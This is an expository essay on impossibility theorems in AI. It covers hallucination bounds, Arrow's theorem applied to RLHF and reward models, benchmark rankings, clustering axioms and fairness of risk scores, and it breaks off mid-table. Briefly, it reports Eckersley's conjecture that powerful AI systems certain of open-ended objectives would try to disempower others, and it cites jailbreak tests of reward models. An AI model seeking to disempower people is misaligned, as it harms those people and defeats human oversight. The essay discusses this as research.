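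They succeed, but their theorem does not guarantee that hallucinations will go away. It assumes that all the answers in the training data are correct. If the questions are about whether programs halt, somebody has to supply the correct answers, and no algorithm can do that in general. The theorem also assumes that people will ask questions with the same probabilities as in the training data. Someone trying to make a model fail will look for questions that are rare in that data.

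The continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, is undecidable in the sense that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it. Suzuki and colleagues point out that a model asked whether the hypothesis is true can correctly reply that those axioms do not settle it.

### Why language models actually hallucinate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. When they asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 across ten trials.

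Undecidability does not explain why a language model miscounts letters or gets a birthday wrong. A program of a few lines can count letters, and a table could hold the birthday of everyone alive. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to the way developers train and test language models.

In the main stage of training, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a huge collection of text. Any such model can also be used as a classifier that labels a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, when this classifier is tested on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. The proof requires that there be many more possible errors than valid statements and that the model's probabilities fit its training data reasonably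 well. No pattern distinguishes a stranger's real birthday from the 364 wrong dates, so the classifier does badly on birthdays missing from the training data, and the model must often invent them.

Under this bound, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this stage, because the proportion of facts that appear only once is a good estimate of how much the data leaves out. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it did not allow for questions from users or for the answer "I don't know".

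Developers then train the model further, often to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model that always guesses will, on average, outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. They propose changing how the existing tests are scored. If a wrong answer lost one point, for example, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it was more likely to be right than wrong.

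Unlike the diagonal proof, this account can be used to predict which questions will cause errors and to find possible changes. It also does not imply that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors but is useless, and that a more useful model could answer when it has good grounds and abstain otherwise.

None of these theorems prevents AI systems from doing research in mathematics. A system can leave some problems open, as mathematicians do, and use a proof checker such as Coq to confirm the proofs it finds.

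## Arrow's theorem and aligning AI with people who disagree

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but no such tool can determine how an AI assistant should answer a question about abortion, because people want different answers. Some people use Arrow's theorem to argue that no AI system can therefore be aligned with everyone:

1. People's values differ.
2. An AI system that serves all of them must combine their preferences.
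3. Arrow's conditions are reasonable requirements for any such combination.
4. No rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, so no acceptable combination exists.

If aligning a system with everyone meant giving everyone their favourite answer, two people who wanted different answers would make it impossible. Arrow's theorem supports a more interesting claim, that there is not even a fair way to compromise. But it shows only that every rule breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions, and whether that makes every rule unacceptable depends on the third step.

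### Conflicts within one person's values

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) mentions Arrow's theorem only briefly. Eckersley thinks the theorem results from constraints that "may not apply to AI systems", namely that people's preferences cannot be compared and that voters need an incentive to be honest. He is right that comparing people's utilities is a way around the theorem. But Arrow assumed nothing about incentives, and his theorem holds even if everyone is honest.

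Eckersley worries more about population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts from a population A of very happy people. It assumes that A is at least as good as any population, however large, in which every life is barely worth living. The argument then changes A in three steps:

1. Make everyone in A a little happier, and add a large number of people whose lives are barely worth living. This does not make things worse.
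2. Give everyone the same welfare, slightly above that of the added people but still barely enough for a life worth living. If step 1 added enough people, the gain in equality makes this at least as good.
3. Make everyone slightly happier, though their lives are still barely worth living. This is an improvement.

The final population is therefore better than A. But every life in it is barely worth living, so A must be at least as good, which is a contradiction.

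This argument applies even when people agree with each other. One person may find all four principles compelling, and the theorem is then an obstacle to aligning an AI system with that person. Eckersley's examples include software that allocates money and doctors' time, which affects how long people live and how many children they have.

Eckersley's solution is to make the system's objectives uncertain. In one version, the system leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that it must leave at least two of the four comparisons in the argument undecided, because any three of them would determine the fourth by transitivity. In another version, the system gives each comparison a probability. Every consistent ranking violates at least one of the four comparisons, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 25 per cent or more. For a cycle of n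 comparisons, the bound is 1/n.

Eckersley concludes that developers should not give high-stakes systems an objective that ranks every outcome. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful AI systems will almost always try to disempower others if they are certain of open-ended objectives. If they are uncertain, he expects them to do so only if the others threaten a wide range of objectives. An uncertain system still has to act, since doing nothing also has consequences. Eckersley suggests asking a human, looking for a better option or choosing at random, but admits that none of these is ideal. An uncertain system can avoid always sacrificing the same principle, but it cannot satisfy all of them.

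### Mishra's argument about human feedback

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers. The paper treats these people, usually called annotators, as voters. In its example, 30 per cent of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, 45 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B.

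Plurality voting picks B, which has the most first choices. If we instead eliminate C, which has the fewest, and transfer its votes, A wins with 55 per cent. Mishra has these two results the wrong way round. He also does not mention that the voters' preferences form a Condorcet cycle, in which A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 70 to 30.

Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can align AI democratically. This is vaguer than Arrow's theorem, which allows many voting rules but shows that each breaks at least one of its conditions. He advises developers to publish the rule they use. That is sensible, since different rules can produce different models from the same annotators' responses.

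He also relies on Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule can handle every combination of preferences, respect all unanimous preferences, and let at least two people each decide one private matter. Mishra illustrates this with two annotators who rank statements about whether a political party is fascist, but the rankings he gives do not make these requirements conflict, because both private decisions and the annotators' only unanimous preference fit the second annotator's ranking.

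Sen's original example, about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, does work and is easy to adapt. Suppose Ruth and Tom each have an AI assistant, and at most one of the assistants will tell crude jokes. Ruth would prefer that neither did, but would rather hers did than Tom's. Tom's first choice is Ruth's assistant, his second is his own, and his last is neither. If Ruth controls her own assistant, "neither" must rank above "Ruth's". If Tom controls his, "Tom's" must rank above "neither". But both prefer "Ruth's" to "Tom's", which completes a cycle.

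Mishra infers that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible and recommends models that are narrowly aligned with particular groups. Narrow models do not avoid Sen's theorem. Ruth and Tom already have separate assistants, and the conflict arises because each cares what the other's assistant does. But people probably care much less about other people's assistants than about their own, so narrow models could still work well. Mishra also claims that every model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, but this does not follow from a theorem about worst cases.

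### Whether Arrow's conditions fit AI

Some combinations of rankings are unlikely for some prompts. If a user asks for the capital of France, nearly all annotators will rank the answers alike. If the answers differ only in length, preferences are probably single-peaked, and majority voting works. But a general-purpose assistant answers millions of prompts. Its developers cannot know in advance which ones will divide people, so they have good reason to want a rule that handles any combination of rankings, unlike the developers of a model that only summarises contracts.

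The case for something like IIA is stronger in AI than in elections. Political candidates decide whether to stand, but the answers that annotators compare are usually sampled from a language model, which may produce ten versions of one answer and only one of another. Halpern, Micha and colleagues warn in their June 2026 survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that the number of near-copies can change what the system learns. However, a rule can ignore near-copies without meeting IIA, which also excludes information about how people rank distinct answers.

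Developers can use inputs other than rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) lists approvals, grades and numerical preferences among the inputs that researchers have studied since Arrow. In practice, developers often collect less information than a ranking provides. If each annotator makes a single comparison, an even split may mean that everyone is indifferent or that two groups have strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough to distinguish such cases under certain assumptions.

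Hardly anyone would give up weak Pareto or accept a dictator. Mishra points out that the no-dictator condition is weak, since it allows two annotators to hold all the power between them. The requirement of a single collective ranking is easier to question. A chatbot gives one answer at a time, so it does not need to rank all possible answers, and it can give different answers to different people. RLHF usually produces a collective ranking anyway, because it scores every answer.

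### How RLHF combines preferences

In the usual form of RLHF, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts how often people will prefer answer a to answer b:

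e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

If options a and b have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers a is 50 per cent. If a scores one point higher, it is about 73 per cent. Fitting a single set of scores makes sense if annotators are trying to judge the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. But if they want different things, it also settles their disagreements. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more broadly that every method of learning from preferences implicitly contains a collective decision rule.

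Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the rule in RLHF is the Borda count if the data is unlimited, every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and the reward model can give each answer any score. If the formula predicts too low an average win rate for an answer, raising that answer's score improves the fit, so at the best fit every answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the answers by their actual average win rates. The Borda count does the same, because it gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

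Suppose that A, B and C are a model's answers, and that the annotators are the five voters from the earlier Borda example, three of whom rank A, B, C and two B, C, A. The average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. If C's score is 0, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55:

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Prediction of the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
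| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

B gets the highest score, even though a majority prefers A to each of the other answers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same combination of rankings, with favourite colours as the options, and calls the result counterintuitive. But B is nobody's last choice, while two of the five annotators like A least. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger support. Critics complain that the rule also favours bland answers. The three annotators who like A best could make it win by pretending to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 0.4.

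The result also depends on which answers the annotators see. Suppose the language model produces three more paraphrases of A, and the annotators are evenly split between the four versions. Each version of A then has an average win rate of 0.54 and B has 0.52, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but developers must still decide how to measure closeness.

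Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the Borda count neglects a minority. A company trains an assistant to advise American students on applying to college. Most of its customers are from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave the grants out. This saves the majority a minor inconvenience but could greatly harm poorer students. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone.

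Their experiments suggest that combining conflicting aims has similar effects. They used a dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7 per cent of cases, one trained only on helpfulness in 52.4 per cent, and one trained on both in 25.1 per cent. A model that estimated a range of scores for each answer, and used a score near the bottom of that range, reduced the figure to 13.4 per cent. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary combined model.

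Developers can change the voting rule without changing the formula. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers record only which answer the majority preferred in each pair. The reward model then ranks answers by how many others they beat, so A comes first in the example. Xiao and colleagues showed in 2025 that RLHF respects majority preferences if a single person labels each comparison, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). This is presumably because one person is always the majority of a group of one. That person's label may still differ from the majority view of all annotators, since a randomly chosen annotator in the example has a 40 per cent chance of preferring B to A.

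### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda count respects unanimous preferences, so RLHF would too if a reward model could give each answer any score. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the answers, so they can't set each answer's score independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. It proves that the Bradley–Terry method, along with a broad family of similar methods, can then rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers.

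A simplified version of their example has four answers with two features, which we can call detail and warmth:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Three annotators like both features but value warmth four times as much as detail, so they rank A, B, D, C. Two annotators dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank D, C, B, A. All five prefer D to C, but the Bradley–Terry method gives C the higher score. It fits a weight of about 0.19 for detail and 0.13 for warmth, so C's extra detail counts for more than D's extra warmth. The comparisons involving A or B dominate the fit because those answers differ so much from the rest, whereas C and D are almost identical.

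The mistake does little harm here for the same reason, and the theorem does not show how often larger mistakes occur. Halpern and colleagues concede that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but point out that every standard voting rule follows it when it occurs. They add that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result beyond weighted sums.

The example also violates what Ge and colleagues call pairwise majority consistency. This requires that if the majority's preferences form a ranking the reward model can produce, the model produces it. Here the majority ranking is A, B, D, C, and the three annotators' own weights would produce it.

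Neither failure is an instance of Arrow's theorem, because a rule designed by Ge and colleagues meets both requirements. From the answers that some choice of weights can rank first, the rule picks the one that wins the most majority contests. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on. It never reverses a unanimous preference. To use it, developers need to know, at least approximately, what the majority prefers in every pair and which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues do not claim that it outperforms existing methods in practice.

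They call their approach linear social choice, and others have since developed it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) relaxes the assumption of a weighted sum to find out what is lost by imposing both requirements. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies a setting with a measure of distance, whereas most earlier work treated the answers as an unstructured list.

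### From scores to behaviour

Halpern and colleagues point out that classical voting theory does not fully fit alignment, partly because a reward model must generalise from the answers, prompts and annotators in its data to others, whereas an election needs to rank only the candidates on the ballot. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) compares the two settings in more detail, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites it for the point that a model may also change while developers are still collecting data.

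The other is that people experience the language model's behaviour, not the reward scores. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), up to a common factor, where r is the answer's reward score and β sets how strongly the reward affects training. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often in the five-annotator example. Because B's score is about 0.3 higher, the trained model gives B about 1.4 times as often as A if β is 1, and about 21 times as often if β is 10. A modest difference in average win rates can therefore nearly eliminate the majority's favourite answer. A reward model can also meet every condition on rankings and still produce a language model that almost always gives the same answer.

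*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) therefore treats whole models as the options. Because a model is a huge collection of numbers, the paper describes models by their impact, which lets it apply results from linear social choice.

### Cycles among many answers

Scores are numbers, so they always form a consistent ranking, but majority preferences may not. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, scores can agree with every majority preference exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. They distinguish this result from Arrow's theorem because they require the scores to follow majorities and Arrow did not.

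With three answers, about 6 per cent of the possible mixes of rankings produce a cycle. If at least three annotators rank the answers at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. For n answers, its probability is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes this as an effect of adding annotators, but the theorem is about adding answers.

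Liu and colleagues extend the result to annotators who do not rank uniformly at random. In the Luce model, each answer has a weight, and an annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. The bound still holds if all the weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, though its constants depend on the number of annotators.

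If the weights of a given set of answers all differ, the majorities in the underlying population are consistent, so the chance of a cycle again falls towards zero as the panel grows. The cycles in this version of the theorem come from asking a fixed number of people about more and more answers of similar quality, so they are not evidence of deep disagreement.

A cycle counts even if it involves only three poor answers that no trained model would give. Whether one answer beats all the others matters more. Liu and colleagues show that such an answer also becomes unlikely to exist as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, the probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many answers make it about ten times smaller. These results justify caution about treating a reward score as what the majority prefers, but only data from actual annotators can show how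 often cycles affect the best answers.

### Choosing answers at random

A model could draw its answer from a lottery instead of always giving the same one. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the answers so that a majority would not, on average, prefer any other answer or lottery to it. In Mishra's example, it gives A with probability 50 per cent, B with 40 per cent and C with 10 per cent. B loses to A by 10 percentage points and C beats A by 40, so the lottery's average margin over always giving A is 0.4 × (−10) + 0.1 × 40 = 0. Its average margin over always giving B or always giving C is also zero.

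Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which applies this idea to language models. Two models compete to produce the answer that people would prefer, and the goal of training is a model that no opponent can beat on average. The method works directly from pairwise preferences, so it does not have to force cyclic preferences into a ranking.

Liu and colleagues present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when no answer beats all the others. In the five-annotator example, A beats both B and C, so the maximal lottery always gives A, even though two of the five like it least. The probabilities also do not match group sizes. In Mishra's example, A is the first choice of 30 per cent of annotators but appears half the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes methods that represent groups in proportion to their size, but these violate pairwise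 majority consistency except in a limiting case.

Maximal lotteries do have an advantage if the aim is to maximize average utility. Halpern and colleagues report results by Gölz and colleagues on distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. Each annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably annotators choose the answer they prefer. For large η, standard reward learning without the penalty for changing the model has a distortion of at least about η and at most a multiple of η². Maximal lotteries have a distortion of at most about η/2, and no method can guarantee less if each annotator makes only one comparison.

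More reliable annotators make the worst case worse because they make fewer mistakes, and mistakes show how strongly people feel. Someone who slightly prefers A will sometimes choose B, while someone who cares a great deal almost never will. If annotators are perfectly reliable, their choices show only which answer they prefer.

### Several models for several groups

A developer can also stop looking for one answer for everyone. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group annotators by demographics or by their choices and train a separate reward model for each group. The system can then show several answers or choose the model that best fits the user. Other methods adapt a shared model to each person from a handful of comparisons, because no one person provides enough data to train a separate model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some work connecting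 personalisation and maximal lotteries with voting theory is still in preprint and is not settled practice.

These methods avoid Arrow's problem when an answer affects only the person who asked for it. But Halpern and colleagues warn that a personalised assistant may reinforce its user's existing beliefs and narrow the information the user sees, and they cite calls to limit personalisation for that reason.

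Some answers also affect other people. If Tom asks how to make a weapon, Ruth has a legitimate interest in what his assistant tells him, even if the answer fits his preferences. Developers therefore need some rules that apply to every user, and people who disagree about those rules will have to settle on one set. Arrow's theorem applies to that decision if people rank three or more possible sets of rules and can rank them in any order.

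## New trade-off theorems about AI on Arrow's model

Arrow's theorem applies to any collection of rankings, whether or not people produced them. Developers often rank AI models by combining their results on many tests, and each test can then count as a voter. Some researchers have instead used Arrow's method to prove new theorems about conditions that each look reasonable but cannot all hold.

### Ranking AI models on many tests

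A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat the models as candidates and the tasks as voters. HELM, one of the benchmarks they study, ranks each model by how often it beats another model on a randomly chosen task. This is the Borda count again, so it violates IIA.

In their example, models 1 and 2 tie, with ten wins each against the other models over nine tasks. A fourth model then joins, and every task still orders the first three as before. The newcomer loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but beats model 1 on three, so model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16. (The paper misprints 16 as 17.)

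This is a direct application of Arrow's theorem, and the condition most open to doubt is unrestricted domain, because tasks that test similar skills rank models alike. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured how much the tasks disagree and how far the ranking can move. For eleven benchmarks that rank models by wins, they kept the top fifth of the models and let an algorithm choose which of the others to add. On more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the greatest possible distance. Rankings were generally easier to disturb on benchmarks whose tasks disagreed more. Because the algorithm searched for the most disruptive selection, the experiment shows how far someone could push a ranking by choosing which models to include, but it gives little evidence of how much rankings change by accident.

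Averaging scores instead of counting wins avoids Arrow's theorem but brings back the problem of comparing utilities, because a point on one task may be much easier to gain than a point on another. Replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones shrinks the gaps between models' scores on that task without changing their order. Zhang and Hardt calculated that such changes could move one model on the OpenLLM leaderboard by 86 per cent of the greatest possible distance.

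### Clustering

Clustering means sorting items into groups by similarity when nobody has said in advance what the groups are. A shop might do this with its customers, or a streaming service with its songs. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, followed Arrow's example and asked which conditions a clustering method can meet. In his setting, a method receives the distance between every pair of points and returns a partition, which puts each point in exactly one cluster. He proposed three conditions:

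- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number does not change the clusters, so it makes no difference whether the distances are in miles or kilometres.
- Richness: for every possible partition, there are some distances for which the method returns it.
- Consistency: if points in the same cluster move closer together and points in different clusters move further apart, the clusters stay the same.

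No method meets all three conditions, and the proof is much shorter than Arrow's:

1. By richness, there are distances d for which the method leaves every point in a cluster of its own, and distances e for which it puts all the points in one cluster.
2. Multiply all the distances in e by a number so large that each becomes greater than the corresponding distance in d. By scale invariance, the method still returns one cluster.
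3. The enlarged distances can also be reached from d by moving every pair of points further apart. In d, all the points are in different clusters, so by consistency they must stay in different clusters. This contradicts step 2.

According to the web notes *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, Kleinberg proved a more general result. If a method meets scale invariance and consistency, it can never return two partitions, for different distances, where one only splits clusters of the other. Richness requires the method to be able to return every partition, including many such pairs, so no method can meet all three conditions.

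Any two of the conditions are compatible when there are at least three points. A method called single linkage starts with every point on its own and keeps joining the two clusters with the smallest gap between them. The rule for when to stop determines which condition fails:

| Stop joining clusters when | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| a chosen number of clusters remains | Richness |
| the next gap is larger than a fixed distance | Scale invariance |
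| the next gap is larger than a fixed fraction of the largest distance | Consistency |

The last rule fails, for example, with three points at distance 1 from each other and a fraction of one half. Every distance is above the limit of 0.5, so the points stay separate. If two of them move to distance 2 from each other, the limit rises to 1 and all three points join into one cluster, although no two points moved closer together.

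*On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) points out that scale invariance and richness conflict when there are only two points. Rescaling can turn the one distance between them into any other, so a scale-invariant method must always give the same answer, which violates richness.

### Replies to the clustering theorem

Most replies criticize the consistency condition. Suppose a method puts four songs, each at distance 1 from every other, in one cluster. If the songs then become two pairs of near copies, with a distance of 0.01 within each pair and still 1 between the pairs, most people would see two clusters. Consistency still requires the method to return one, because no distance within the original cluster has grown. Kleinberg also showed that k-means, one of the most widely used clustering methods, violates consistency,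 which seems to be evidence against the condition at least as much as against k-means.

*How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) recounts Kleinberg's own observation that the conflict disappears if clusters may split when the distances change in this way and the method need not be able to put every point in its own cluster. One rule that meets these weaker conditions joins any two points whose distance is at most twice the smallest distance in the data. It puts the original four songs in one cluster and the near copies in two.

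In 2008 Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman studied measures that score the quality of every partition, rather than methods that pick one. For such a measure, consistency requires only that a partition's score not fall when its clusters become tighter and further apart. In the song example, the score of the single cluster may rise while the score of the two pairs rises more, so the best partition can change. Ben-David and Ackerman showed that their versions of all three conditions are compatible.

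In 2009 Reza Zadeh and Ben-David kept Kleinberg's setting but let the user choose the number of clusters. Richness then applies only to partitions with that number of clusters, and single linkage meets all three conditions. They also found a set of conditions that only single linkage meets, which helps a user decide whether it suits a task. In 2018 Vincent Cohen-Addad and colleagues required consistency only when the best number of clusters, as judged by a cost function, stays the same. Single linkage meets their conditions too, and so does k-means when the data falls into clear clusters.

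*Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) proves that Kleinberg's conflict also arises in networks, where only some pairs of points are linked, and shows that a new consistency condition avoids it. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026) considers methods that return clusters within clusters. Such a method can report two pairs of songs inside a larger group of four, so it does not have to choose between the fine partition and the coarse one.

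Nobody has refuted Kleinberg's theorem, but it hasn't stopped people from clustering data. Researchers used it to find out which of its conditions they didn't really want, which makes it what Dardashti calls a "go theorem".

### Fair risk scores

Fairness was harder to settle because people had strong reasons to want every condition. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of the black defendants as higher risk, but 23.5 per cent of the white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that the scores were equally accurate for both groups, in the sense that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In the lecture slides *Impossibilities in Computing*, Rudra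 (2024) says that both sides were correct.

Alexandra Chouldechova published a formula in 2017 that shows how this can happen. It connects four quantities for a tool that flags some people as high risk:

- the base rate p, which is the share of the group who reoffend;
- the precision q, which is the share of flagged people who reoffend;
- the miss rate m, which is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag;
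- the false positive rate, which is the share of the people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.

In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the tool flags Np(1 − m) of them. These make up a share q of everyone it flags, so for each reoffender it flags, it also flags (1 − q)/q people who do not reoffend. That makes Np(1 − m)(1 − q)/q wrongly flagged people, out of N(1 − p) who do not reoffend. Dividing one by the other gives

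false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q × (1 − m).

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only exception, for a tool that flags any reoffenders at all, is perfect precision. Suppose precision is 60 per cent, the miss rate is 35 per cent, and the base rates are 50 and 30 per cent:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
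| People | 600 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 300 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 195 | 195 |
| Others flagged | 130 | 130 |
| Precision | 195/325 = 60% | 195/325 = 60% |
| Miss rate | 105/300 = 35% | 105/300 = 35% |
| False positive rate | 130/300 = 43% | 130/700 = 19% |

One could require equal false positive rates and let another quantity differ. To lower group A's rate to 19 per cent at the same precision, the tool would have to miss about 72 per cent of that group's reoffenders, twice the share it misses in group B.

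Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They required scores to be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30 per cent of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend. They also required "balance", meaning that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do non-reoffenders.

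The proof starts by adding up the scores in one group. If ten people have a score of 0.3, their scores add up to 3, and by calibration three of them reoffend. All the scores in a group therefore add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. Dividing by the size of the group gives

(1 − p)x + py = p.

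Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If y is less than 1, the equation rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The left side is then the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If the base rates differ, y must be 1 and x must be 0, so the scores predict perfectly who will reoffend.

The conflict in these theorems arises every time base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, whereas Arrow's theorem is a worst-case claim. Chouldechova's formula gives the size of the conflict, which shrinks as predictions improve, unlike the conflict between Arrow's conditions. If precision in the example rose to 95 per cent and the miss rate fell to 5 per cent, the false positive rates would be 5 and 2 per cent.

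### Whether fairness requires all the conditions

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that most of these conditions are not requirements of fairness. In his thought experiment, people in two rooms each hold a coin, and a program predicts whether each coin will land heads. The program uses only the coin's true chance of heads, which is printed on it, so it seems perfectly fair to everyone.

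Suppose one room has ten coins with an 80 per cent chance of heads and ten with a 20 per cent chance, while another has ten coins at 60 per cent and ten at 40. A program predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50 per cent. On average, half the coins in each room land heads, but the false positive rate is 20 per cent in the first room and 40 per cent in the second. Precision and miss rates also differ. Hedden concluded that a fair predictor can violate all the usual statistical conditions except calibration. If so, the theorems do not show that requirements of fairness conflict.

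The example of groups A and B supports him on false positive rates. Group B could consist of the 600 people in group A plus 400 others whom the tool does not flag and who do not reoffend. Adding these 400 lowers the false positive rate from 43 to 19 per cent, but the tool treats the first 600 as before.

In *People are not coins* (2022), Eleonora Viganò and colleagues replied that predictions about people seldom use a known chance that belongs to the individual. Such predictions usually rely on data about similar people, and fairness may then require more than it does for coins. Fabian Beigang argued in 2023 that the conditions should compare people in the two groups only after matching them on relevant characteristics, and that in this form the conditions are compatible.

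Hedden's argument shows that unequal false positive rates do not prove a tool unfair. But his coins are labelled with the correct chances, and court records do not provide the correct chances of crime because they count arrests or convictions instead. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still exaggerate how many crimes that group commits. Unequal error rates are then a reason to examine the data, even if equalising the rates would not be the right remedy.

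Rudra groups the fairness conflict with Arrow's theorem as a problem with an exact definition and no solution, and suggests solving an approximate version. An approximate answer still requires someone to decide which kind of error matters more, and a court may reasonably decide differently from a hospital.

### Hallucination as an auction

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, uses economics to explain why language models make things up. Suppose someone asks a model how the talks between two countries ended. The model has information that the countries were negotiating and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but none about the outcome. Answering only "I don't know" would leave out useful information, while describing a treaty that cuts tariffs by 15 per cent would mean inventing the details. The model could also give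 the information it has and state that it lacks the rest, but Karpowicz says this may disappoint the user.

That last answer seems perfectly good, so the example does not establish an impossibility. The theorem concerns an abstract auction inside the model. The bidders are its components, such as attention heads, which select information from different parts of the text. Each component reports some of what it knows, gets some value from the model's answer, and makes or receives a payment. Karpowicz wants four properties:

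- Truthfulness: honest reporting is each component's best strategy, whatever the others report.
- Information conservation: the payments add up to zero.
- Participation: no component with relevant knowledge is worse off for taking part.
- Optimality: the answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

The proof relies on a 1977 theorem by the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions, an auction that always makes honesty the best strategy and always picks the best outcome must use one kind of payment. Each bidder receives the outcome's total value to the others, adjusted by an amount that depends only on the others' reports. A bidder then gains from a lie only if it increases the total value to everyone, which is impossible if the auction already picks the best outcome.

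With two components, and leaving aside a term for the cost of errors, these payments add up to zero only if the total value of the answer splits into two amounts, one that depends only on the first component's report and one that depends only on the second's. Suppose the value of an answer is the number of relevant facts it contains, and it contains only facts that a component has revealed:

| Components that reveal their fact | Value if they know different facts | Value if they know the same fact |
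|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1 |
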